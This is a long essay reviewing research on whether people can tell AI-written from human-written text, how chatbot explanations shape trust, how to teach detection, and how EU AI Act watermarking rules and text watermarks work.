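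The suspicion is partly justified. Good prose used to be some evidence of a writer's education and care, and it is weaker evidence now. Readers who give less credit for polish are adjusting for a real change, and they can do so with every text without deciding who used a chatbot.

Most readers can't tell machine writing from human writing well enough to accuse a particular person fairly. The untrained readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment were hardly more likely to suspect machine-written articles than human-written ones. If readers like these lose trust in the writers they suspect, they penalise people who wrote their own articles almost as often as people who used AI.

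Machine wording doesn't prove that a writer was insincere. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, writers preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. The AI versions also made their views seem more extreme, which most writers said they didn't want, yet they edited the AI's paragraph less than a quarter of the time. Readers who assume such a paragraph is fake will therefore often be wrong about the writer, though it may overstate how strongly the writer holds the view.

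Unlike readers, institutions can require people to disclose their use of AI. The Caine Prize will now require publishers to declare any use of AI in the stories they submit, and shortlisted writers to make a declaration too. This will reduce guessing only if people answer honestly, and the experiments on disclosure suggest why some won't. A writer who admits to checking grammar with a chatbot may lose the judges' trust, while one who keeps quiet probably won't be caught. Writers who didn't use AI can still be accused of it, and will need to have kept their drafts to defend themselves.

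## Do beliefs about AI writing lead people to misjudge what AI can do?

Beliefs about writing can lead people to underrate AI or to overrate it. Someone who expects machine prose to be clumsy will attribute good machine prose to people, and so may underrate AI. Someone who takes fluent, detailed prose as a sign of knowledge may overrate a chatbot's answers, because a chatbot can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. The same person might be sure that no chatbot could have written a moving wedding speech, yet accept a chatbot's tax advice because it ran to three well-organised paragraphs.

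### Good machine prose that readers credit to people

As in the toupee fallacy, a reader who attributes every clumsy text to a machine and every good one to a person never notices the texts that would correct her belief that machines write badly. Real readers make this kind of error. Porter and Machery's readers judged ChatGPT's poems to be human more often than the real poets' poems, and the Czech readers tended to think the more readable passage was human, though it was usually GPT-4o's. But not everyone expects machines to write badly. The experienced teachers who attributed most of ChatGPT's weak essays to pupils seem to have expected machine prose to be good, and readers like them have no reason to underrate AI's writing.

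Readers who think "a person must have written this" may go on to think "AI can't write like this", but that is an inference. To test it, researchers would have to ask readers how well AI can write, show them a text, reveal that a machine wrote it, and ask again. No experiment seems to have done this. Nakano and colleagues came close, but after the disclosure they only asked readers to rate the supposed author again.

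Readers who admire a passage and then learn that AI wrote it might not raise their estimate of AI at all, because they can lower their opinion of the passage instead. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people to choose between a passage by GPT-4 and one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in each of 30 literary styles. People chose GPT-4's passage more often when swapped labels attributed it to Queneau. The effect was modest, equivalent to about 14 percentage points if the choices were close to evenly split. AI models that made the same choices favoured the "human" label about two and a half times as strongly.

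Misattribution also matters less to people who use chatbots, because they see a lot of machine prose and know where it came from. People who have never used one are probably the most likely to underrate AI. Even among readers who can't tell AI writing from human writing, opinions of AI may depend on other things. Milička and colleagues expected people with more positive attitudes towards AI to be better at recognising its texts, but found no systematic relationship.

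### Long explanations and confident readers

There is much better evidence for the opposite error. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Few participants knew the subjects well, so they mostly had to rely on the explanations.

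The researchers also recorded the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which participants never saw. This made it possible to measure how often a right answer picked at random had a higher probability than a wrong answer picked at random. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for the 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | Answers that were right | Right answer ranked higher, by the model's probability | Right answer ranked higher, by people |
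|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 63% | 78% | 59% |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the explanations, although the models' own probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were right. People were also overconfident on average on the multiple-choice questions.

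The size of that overconfidence is hard to generalise from. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, so the models did much worse than they would on a random selection. Someone who had learned from experience that a chatbot is usually right would look overconfident on these questions. Current models would also get many more of them right, so the same confidence would be easier to justify.

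In a second experiment, 179 people saw a model's responses in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words, the median short one had 34, and the versions with no explanation had about nine. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer. When long explanations were compared with short ones, the data were 25 times as likely if length raised confidence as if it made no difference, and the evidence for short explanations over none was even stronger. But longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

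The words "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence a lot, so readers do respond to statements about an answer's reliability. People's confidence fitted the models' accuracy better when the analysis included only ratings for which the stated certainty matched the model's own probability.

The researchers decided who saw which version, so this is good evidence that length itself raises trust in an answer. It is weaker evidence about fluency, because both versions were fluent. A longer explanation also contains more apparent reasons, so people may have been responding to the reasoning rather than the style. No one asked the participants whether they saw detail as a sign of knowledge.

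It is also unclear whether the misplaced confidence hurt them much. People in the multiple-choice groups also had to answer the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. A person who knows little about a subject may do best to follow a mediocre adviser, even if they can't tell when it is wrong. Overconfidence would do more harm to someone who could have checked the answer but didn't.

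An AI's answer can also affect the reader's own beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people held their views more strongly after seeing an AI's response in a fact-checking task, and the change was smaller for matters of opinion. That could be reasonable if the AI was usually right about the facts.

### From one answer to other tasks

Good prose will mislead people about AI in general only if they generalise from writing to other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people generalising about an unnamed model. Each person estimated how likely the model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test items, in subjects from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

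People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would produce enough changes to study. By the program's estimates, a wrong answer changes a person's expectations about another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32%. For example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour lowers expectations about chemistry, but a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect expectations about arithmetic.

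These expectations often fail because a model's abilities don't go together the way a person's do. People who saw a version of Meta's Llama 2 correctly answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy thought it more likely to recognise which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, but it got that question wrong. Vafa and colleagues show how this can make a better model less useful. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics and get more wrong answers than with the first.

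Their own measurements only slightly support this in practice. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it was more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models tested, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest. If users required 99% certainty, GPT-4 came last, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The scores also depend on the program's estimates of what people would expect.

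Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise this way because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI. In their study, ChatGPT solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, against 67% for the average person. Its failures were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants nevertheless lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in the percentage of people who failed it, roughly half as much as they lowered their estimate for another person.

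The same assumption can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were the sort of mistake a person might make, such as explaining where to install a baby's car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, as if the chatbot had answered that question with advice about baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the strange mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 and 15 people in these groups, respectively, went on to use the chatbot, so the evidence about actual use is limited.

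Style could mislead people in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone who concludes from a foreign speaker's basic grammar mistakes that the speaker is poorly educated. Native speakers who write well do tend to be better educated, but a reader who applies that rule to a chatbot will think it ignorant when its prose is clumsy and knowledgeable when its prose is good. Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this with prose, but another of their experiments comes close.

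In that experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI. The AI was better at problems people find hard and worse at ones they find easy, so the best policy was to use it only for the hard ones. For half the participants, the researchers gave the AI a name, made its answers appear as if someone were typing them, and described what it did in human terms. The other half saw a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the second. The AI's record was the same in both groups, so its human-like presentation must have made people generalise more from its successes.

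Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far people's expectations of an AI assistant carry over from one task to the next. They had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten items of each task and saw the correct answer after every one. If a person's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis.

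Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three, and a system's record in one area is some evidence about the next. Within each task, though, people moved their estimates only about half as far as the evidence warranted, so an early impression of a chatbot lasts longer than it should. The earlier *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence against it.

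None of the three tasks involved writing prose. Biswas and colleagues conjecture that a user who sees a chatbot write fluently may expect it to be equally reliable about facts.

### Knowing how the tool works

If mistaken beliefs about how machines write lead people to trust AI wrongly, accurate ones might help. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant worked, including that a language model produced the suggestions and a filter removed some of them. Everyone then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, and the researchers planted a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

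The researchers expected the people who knew more to catch more mistakes. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions the better-informed group accepted contained mistakes, against 22% in the other group. In the main experiment, however, the better-informed group accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and the grammar program Grammarly proposed more corrections to their finished letters. Their letters were as relevant, clear and appropriate in tone as the other group's. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people relied on it too much, but they urge caution about this interpretation.

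The caution is justified, partly because only 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this affected which suggestions people accepted, but they did not run the same check on the corrections Grammarly proposed. Watching a video twice as long may also have tired people, and the result reversed the pilot's, so it could reverse again. Participants learned how the system produces text, but not what machine prose looks like. The experiment is a reason to doubt that explaining the system more accurately will by itself make people trust it the right amount.

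### Does spotting machine text protect a reader?

Even perfect recognition of machine text helps a reader avoid false claims only to the extent that machine texts on the subject are false more often than human ones. If a tenth of health articles are wrong, whether people or machines wrote them, knowing who wrote an article doesn't help her decide whether to believe it.

Recognising AI made no visible difference in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 99 students at a Polish university each read one of three GPT-4-written dialogues in which a user asks an AI assistant about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one included unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one invented its science, claiming that the electromagnetic fields of muscles realign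 the nerves. On a seven-point credibility scale, students gave the accurate dialogue an average of 5.3, the one with unsupported claims 3.7 and the one with invented science 3.4.

The researchers then asked who had created the dialogue. About 62% of the students said AI was involved, 28% thought it was a conversation between two people, and the rest weren't sure. Credibility ratings were almost identical in the three groups, at 4.11, 4.18 and 4.10. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that people judge what a text says separately from who or what wrote it.

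That goes further than the data allow, because these averages combine the true dialogue with the false ones. Students who read the accurate dialogue were the most likely to recognise AI, at 70%, and those who read the mildly false one were the least likely, at 48%. This alone should have made the average rating about 0.15 points higher among students who recognised AI than among the rest, but it was about 0.05 points lower. So recognising AI may have lowered credibility ratings slightly, though with 99 students the gap could easily be chance. If the effect is real, we can't tell from the published averages whether it made students more sceptical of the false dialogues, which would protect them, or of the accurate one, which would be a loss. It could be both, since the "AI-generated" label in Altay and Gilardi's experiment made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

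Intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's own views may be wrong, did predict scepticism. Students who rated themselves as humbler found the two false dialogues less credible, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.46, but there was almost no relationship for the accurate one. Humility was unrelated to whether students recognised AI. Each group had only 33 students and read a single dialogue, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive.

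People seem to regard recognising falsehood and recognising AI writing as different skills. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), participants judged tweets by people and by GPT-3, some of them false. After judging the tweets but before learning their scores, participants' confidence that they could recognise disinformation had risen from 3.05 to 3.49 out of 5, while their confidence that they could recognise AI's tweets had dropped from about 2.7 to 1.7. Their confidence may not match how well they did.

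### How strong is the link?

Beliefs about style probably have a small effect on how far people trust AI systems in general. Suppose the woman who admired the wedding speech learns that a chatbot wrote it, and raises her estimate of AI's writing ability by 20 points. At the rate of carry-over that Biswas and colleagues measured, her estimate of its ability at an unrelated task would rise by roughly 6 to 9 points. Her estimate of its writing might rise by less than 20 points, because people readily mark down a text once they know a machine wrote it.

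A person's general attitude to machines could easily matter more. In the same experiment, people's expectations of the assistant before it had done anything were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People with more AI literacy also expected more of it. This makes it hard to interpret any survey that finds a link between beliefs about AI writing and trust in AI, because someone who dislikes the technology may believe both that it writes badly and that it gets things wrong.

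The best-supported finding is only that the length of a chatbot's explanation and the certainty of its wording affect how much people believe that particular answer. No experiment seems to have measured both what people believe about dashes, grammar or tone in AI writing and how much they then rely on a chatbot for tasks other than writing.

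## How should the public be taught about what AI can do?

Nobody seems to have tested whether correcting people's ideas about dashes and grammar changes how far they rely on chatbots. Schools, exam boards and newspapers still teach people about AI writing, mostly by listing signs that a machine wrote a text.

### Lists of signs

The British list with the most serious consequences comes from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents exam boards. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) gives teachers 16 "potential indicators" that a student has passed off a chatbot's work as their own. The list does not include dashes or the word "delve". Some indicators are signs of careless copying, such as American spelling, untraceable references, or a chatbot's own warning about the limits of its answer. Teachers need to know the student to notice others, such as typed work from someone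 who normally writes by hand, or a style unlike that of earlier essays.

Comparing a new essay with an old one is a sounder method than looking for suspicious words, because readers do better when they have two texts to compare. The teachers who did badly in experiments were judging essays by strangers, so their scores don't show how well this method works. Nobody seems to have measured that, and a student who improves quickly will also stop sounding like their old essays. JCQ adds caveats to a few items, noting for example that students can tell a chatbot to write at a lower level. Its suggestion to look for a lack of references to recent events is outdated because chatbots can now search the web.

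JCQ describes a case that began with such signs. An examiner reported a typed GCSE religious studies script because it had frequent American spellings and seemed too sophisticated for the level. Detection software gave it a high probability of AI use, the student denied using AI, and the exam board took away all the marks for that component. The school later judged that the student's marks didn't fit their earlier results, and an investigation found that the computer had been connected to the internet during the exam. The examiner's suspicion was probably correct. JCQ doesn't name the software or give its false-alarm rate.

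In England, the government's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) gives school leaders a message to pass on to teachers: "If something doesn't sound like them, question it." It then asks teachers to talk to the student about how they did the work before starting any formal procedure. That conversation can provide evidence that a list of signs of AI writing can't, because a student who wrote an essay can usually explain it. A mistake could make a student lose a qualification. In 2025, students lost a whole GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases, though that figure seems to cover all rule-breaking, not just AI use.

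The University of Calgary (2025) discourages the use of detectors, partly because they wrongly flag human work. It also gives readers phrases to watch for, such as "stands as a", and admits that plenty of people use them without AI. The list will produce false alarms too, but researchers have measured how often this happens only for the main detectors, not for people using the list.

Calgary took its examples from Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a page that volunteer editors maintain to help one another find undisclosed machine text in the encyclopedia. The page is more careful than the lists based on it. The editors limit its scope to Wikipedia, point out that chatbots learned these habits from human writing, and say that one or two suspicious words may be a coincidence. They also tell readers "Do not rely too much on your own judgment", cite research on how badly people do at spotting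 machine text, and link to a quiz on it.

They date their lists of words as well. The list for 2023 to mid-2024, the period of GPT-4, has 19 entries, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal". The list for mid-2026 onwards, the period of GPT-6, has 13, including "quietly", "steady" and "dependable". No word appears on both. A reader who learned only the first list would now be looking for the wrong words. The page's caution about detectors is also out of date, because it relies partly on studies from 2025 and the best detectors have improved since.

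Most people learn about the list second-hand, and its cautions tend to get left out. *How to disguise your AI writing* (Smith, 2025), an article in the business magazine *Fast Company*, recommended the list both to people who want to spot AI writing and to people who want to hide their own. It begins by assuming that most people know bad AI writing when they see it, which is roughly the belief that the editors warn against. The Decoder, a technology news site, did advise readers to look for several signs together. It also told them that detectors are no substitute for human judgement, but it left out the warning about human judgement.

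### Does training help?

The most direct test of teaching people the signs of machine writing came before chatbots. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 American online workers to judge whether people or a language model had written each of five short texts, which were stories, local news articles or recipes. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

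The researchers then gave 1,170 new people one of three kinds of training before they judged the GPT-3 texts. The first was a set of instructions saying that repetition and factual errors could be useful signs, while grammar, spelling and style could mislead. The second was practice on three texts, with the right answer and a short explanation after each. The third showed each of those three texts beside one from the other source and asked which one the machine wrote.

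| Training | Correct answers | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Three examples with answers | 55% | 65% |
| Three pairs with answers | 53% | 53% |

Only practice with examples made a statistically significant difference overall, and the difference was not significant for any single kind of text. Practice with examples raised accuracy by about 5 points, but it also raised the share of "definitely" answers (last column) by about 14 points, which is more worrying. If the trained readers' less certain answers were right half the time, their "definitely" answers were right only about 58% of the time.

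After training, readers correctly identified about 50% of the machine-written texts, up from about 36%, but they also mistook about 40% of the human texts for machine writing, up from about 36%. The training partly taught them to answer "machine" more often. That was a useful correction here, because untrained readers had attributed two thirds of the texts to people when only half were human.

Training changed what people looked for. When Clark and colleagues classified readers' explanations, remarks about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33% after practice with examples, and remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%. Remarks about what machines can or can't do fell from 28% to 18%. One untrained reader had attributed a GPT-3 story about a pirate to a person, reasoning that a machine wouldn't understand the pirate's wish to be home with his wife and son. The training helped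 most with stories, perhaps because the examples included a story by a machine.

Three practice texts are very few, and *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) gave people many more through an online game of the same name. It collected 21,646 usable judgements from students on an AI course at the University of Pennsylvania. Each round began with a sentence written by a person, then added up to nine more, one at a time. At some point a model, usually a version of GPT-2, might take over, and the player had to say when. The round ended with that guess, and the game revealed whether a person or the model had written each sentence.

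Players picked exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. In rounds where a machine took over, they picked one of its sentences 72.3% of the time, so they often noticed the change a little late. Even on an easy version, in which the text switched to an unrelated news article, they averaged only 2.75 points out of 5.

One group of students received extra course credit for playing for half an hour, whatever their score, and did not improve with practice. The other group received a detailed guide to models' errors, with worked examples, and earned credit according to their points. Their scores rose as they played, with a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and score. In an exit survey, the best predictor of a player's score was whether they said they had read the guide.

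Because the second group had both the guide and the incentive, the experiment can't separate their effects, and keen students may have been more likely to read the guide. Seeing the answers was not enough, since both groups saw them. The scoring rule also had a flaw, because some players found they could earn points without reading by always choosing the last sentence, and the researchers had to remove their answers.

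In Penn Engineering's *In Question*, a university magazine article about the game, Dugan warns that models' errors have changed and will go on changing, so people will need to keep training. The students learned to spot errors such as recipes that called for an ingredient missing from the list, which would be poor preparation for reading a current chatbot's recipe.

### Why feedback helps in some experiments

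Telling people the right answer after each judgement helped Czech readers a good deal but made almost no difference to people who judged freelancers' profiles. The table compares those two results with the game.

| Who judged | Texts | How they saw them | Effect of seeing the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech readers | Mixed Czech prose, GPT-4o | In pairs | 65% right, against 55% without answers |
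| Readers of freelancers' profiles | Short English profiles, models from before ChatGPT | One at a time | 51% right, against 50% without answers |
| Students playing the game | English news, stories, recipes and speeches, mostly GPT-2 | One sentence at a time | Improvement only with a guide and a reward for points |

Pairs are easier to judge than single texts, but that explains only part of the difference. In the standard model of such judgements, the Czech scores of 65% and 55% with pairs correspond to about 61% and 54% with single texts. Feedback would still have added about 7 points, compared with 1 for the profiles.

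A better explanation is that there was less to learn from the profiles, since even a rule built from the best signs was right only 59% of the time. GPT-4o's Czech passages differed consistently from the human ones, but many participants had the difference backwards. With feedback, people can correct a rule that is reliably wrong much faster than they can learn to combine a dozen weak signs.

The language may matter too, since a model may write less naturally in Czech than in English. So may the age of the model and the kind of text, but no experiment has varied one of these while keeping everything else the same. Until one does, the safest interpretation is that feedback helps when the texts contain a difference that a person can learn in a few dozen tries.

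### Side effects

Teaching people to be suspicious of false claims can also make them doubt true ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation all made people less likely to believe both false and true claims.

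The harm a warning does depends on how much of what people read is true. Suppose that 5 of every 100 headlines are false, and a warning makes people doubt every headline slightly more. They then doubt 19 true headlines more for each false one. "AI-generated" labels have also made readers doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

The mix of texts in a lesson may itself affect learners. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) varied the share of false headlines that Americans saw from 17% to 83%. People who saw more false headlines were no better at telling true from false, but they trusted the news less and became more overconfident about their ability. A lesson made up mainly of fakes could have the same result.

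Research on AI literacy is mixed, so a broader course about AI may not be safer than practice with fakes. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use AI to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people in an earlier sample who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

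Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it, apparently because it struck them as magical when it did things that seem to need a human mind. If that is the reason, explaining how a chatbot works could make people less keen on it.

The two results are compatible, since someone who knows more about AI may be less impressed by it and still overrate their own work with it. Both are mainly correlations, so neither shows how a course would affect the people who take it. They do suggest that a course shouldn't aim to raise or lower trust in AI. If a pupil who refuses to use chatbots starts using one for translation, and another stops asking one for medical doses, both have improved, but the average level of trust may not change.

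### What to teach

Practice at spotting machine-written text, with the answers shown, has better evidence behind it than a list of signs to look for. Clark and colleagues' written instructions did little, and the game suggests that answers work better with an explanation of what gave the text away. Because the same kind of practice raised readers' confidence faster than their accuracy, students should write down how sure they are of each answer, to show whether the lesson is making them overconfident.

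At least half the practice texts should be written by people, and some of those should look machine-made, such as a formal letter full of dashes, a bland press release, or an essay by a careful writer whose first language isn't English. Untrained readers have mistaken neutral journalism for machine writing, and in one test early detectors flagged most of the essays by non-native English writers. Readers who see only machine texts with the famous signs will learn that those signs work, because the lesson includes no counterexamples.

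The machine texts used in teaching need to come from current models. In Clark and colleagues' study, readers did slightly better than chance with GPT-2's texts, but a different group did no better than chance with GPT-3's. One of the practised readers who had done very well with earlier models identified only a sixth of o1-pro's articles. Any list of signs that a teacher hands out should give its date and the models and kind of writing it covers, as Wikipedia's word lists partly do.

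Students also need to learn about base rates, because training alone won't protect the people they accuse. Suppose that 20 of 100 essays are machine text, and a reader does as well as Clark and colleagues' best-trained group, which caught 50% of machine text and wrongly flagged 40% of human text. The reader would accuse 42 writers, 10 correctly and 32 wrongly. About 24% of the accusations would be right, compared with 20% for someone accusing people at random.

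Worksheets should ask "Who wrote this?" and "Is it true?" as separate questions. The Polish students who recognised that AI had written a health dialogue found it about as credible as those who didn't, so recognising it gave them no visible protection. Readers can protect themselves from a false claim about muscles and nerves by looking it up, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Finally, the lesson should show what AI does well. Many of Clark and colleagues' readers went wrong because they underestimated the machine, and a lesson made up only of chatbots failing at arithmetic would reinforce that mistake. Showing only failures could also put people off a useful system, as happened with the parents who lost trust in an advice chatbot after seeing its stranger errors. Showing only successes would encourage people to overestimate AI, since they tend to generalise from one ability to others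 that seem related.

### A 40-minute lesson

The following lesson is an untested sketch for a class of about 30 pupils aged 15 or over. With small changes, it would also work in a library or a workplace.

The teacher needs 24 texts of about 100 words on everyday subjects. People wrote twelve of them before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so there is little doubt about their origin. The other twelve are by current models from at least two companies, on the same subjects. At least four of the human texts should look machine-made, and at least four of the machine texts should look casual. Each text contains one factual claim that a pupil could check, and six of these claims are false. The teacher divides the texts into three sets of eight. Each set has four human texts and four machine texts, and one text of each kind contains a false claim.

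| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | Pupils judge the first set alone, without answers |
| 7–17 | The class judges the second set one text at a time, and the teacher gives the answer and discusses the reasons after each |
| 17–23 | The class works out how many of its accusations would be right if 20 of 100 texts were machine text, and then if 80 were |
| 23–30 | Pupils judge the third set alone, without answers |
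| 30–36 | The teacher gives the answers, looks up one of the false claims, and has a chatbot do one task it does well and one it does badly |
| 36–40 | The class adds up its results |

For each text, pupils say whether a person or a machine wrote it, how sure they are on a scale from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%, and how much they believe the claim on a scale from 1 to 7.

The class can use the first and third sets to calculate its hit rate, false-alarm rate, calibration and trust in the accurate claims. For calibration, the teacher counts how many of the verdicts that pupils gave with at least 90% confidence were right. If pupils gave 60 such verdicts and 33 were right, they learn that they were overconfident, which people seldom find out in daily life.

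The hit rate alone could make a bad lesson look good. If hits and false alarms both rise from 40% to 60%, the class has become more suspicious but no more accurate. Lower ratings for the accurate claims in the third set would also be a bad result, even if the hit rate rose. Ideally, pupils would believe the false claims less and the accurate ones as much as before, although telling them apart often requires looking them up rather than reading more closely.

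One class is too small to show whether the lesson works. Thirty pupils make 240 judgements in each test, and chance would typically move the difference between the two accuracy scores by four or five percentage points, about as much as Clark and colleagues' best training achieved. A school would need to pool the results of many classes and, ideally, compare them with classes that spent the time on something else. Half the pupils should take the two tests in the opposite order, in case one set of texts is easier.

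An individual pupil's score means even less. Someone who guesses every time will get at least six of eight texts right about one time in seven. A pupil who gets seven out of eight and leaves believing they have a gift may be worse off than before, and the teacher should say so.

### Labels and records of origin

Even a very good lesson is unlikely to teach most people to tell reliably whether a person or a machine wrote an email. The alternative is for the text to carry a record of its origin, which the European Union now requires in some cases.

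Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark the output of generative AI in a form that software can read and recognise as AI-generated. Deployers, who use the systems, must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake or at certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

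These duties began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave some companies longer. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. That extension has ended, so the marking duty now covers older systems too. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies that ignore it face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Reed Smith, nobody has to go back and mark content that a system generated before 2 August.

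CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* explains that publishers need not disclose AI-generated text on public matters if a person has reviewed it or it has been under editorial control, and that routine corrections of spelling and grammar are exempt. A newspaper whose editors check a machine-written article can therefore publish it without a label, so readers cannot assume that every unlabelled article was written by a person.

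A hidden mark in text usually lies in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the program uses the previous token and a secret rule to divide its vocabulary into two groups before it picks each new token, and slightly favours one group. A detector that has the rule counts the tokens from the favoured groups. If the groups are of equal size, these tokens should make up about 50% of unmarked text.

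Suppose the program's preference raises that share to 65%. A marked passage of 200 tokens would then contain about 130 favoured tokens. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages of that length would contain as many. Short texts are hard for this method too, because a marked email of 40 tokens would contain about 26 favoured tokens, and roughly 4% of unmarked emails of that length would contain at least as many by chance.

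A watermark has an advantage over signs of style because its false-alarm rate can be calculated. That rate doesn't depend on whether the writer likes dashes, learned English as an adult or has picked up a chatbot's vocabulary, and it doesn't change when a company gives its model a new personality. Editing weakens the watermark, because the words a person substitutes fall into the favoured group only by chance. In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected complaints that watermarking makes writing worse, and that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text.

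Ball (2026), who writes technical documentation, makes the most telling objection in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. A company can meet the marking duty in full while the person who receives the text learns nothing from the mark, because only a detector can read it. The European Commission presented the rules as a way to help people recognise AI content, but for that to happen, someone has to build the detector into the email program or web browser. On the day the extension ended, the EU was still writing its common technical standards for marks and for making detectors work with one another, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

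A missing mark is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text. If 300 of 1,000 posts are machine text and the mark survives in 60% of them, the detector finds 180 and misses 120. Those 120 are among the 820 posts without a mark, or about one in seven. Some people will use models that add no mark or paraphrase the output, and people with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. Visible labels have a different drawback. Readers trust both the text and the writer less once they know that AI was involved, even when the text is accurate.

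Writers can keep their own records. The Caine Prize's organisers relied on drafts and metadata when they cleared Simbarashe Kundizeza, and JCQ asks teachers to look at intermediate stages of coursework. Students who use AI as a source must name the tool, give the date, and keep a copy of their questions and its answers. But relying on such records burdens honest writers, many of whom never thought to save a draft, and a determined cheat could ask a chatbot for a plausible rough draft.

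The current European rules would do little for the woman with the email. If her colleague had a chatbot write the message, the chatbot's provider must mark the text, but he doesn't have to tell her, because an email about a meeting is not a publication on a matter of public interest. If he only had his commas corrected, the exemption for routine corrections probably applies and there may be no mark. In either case, the email is about 40 words long, and her email program has no button to check for a mark.
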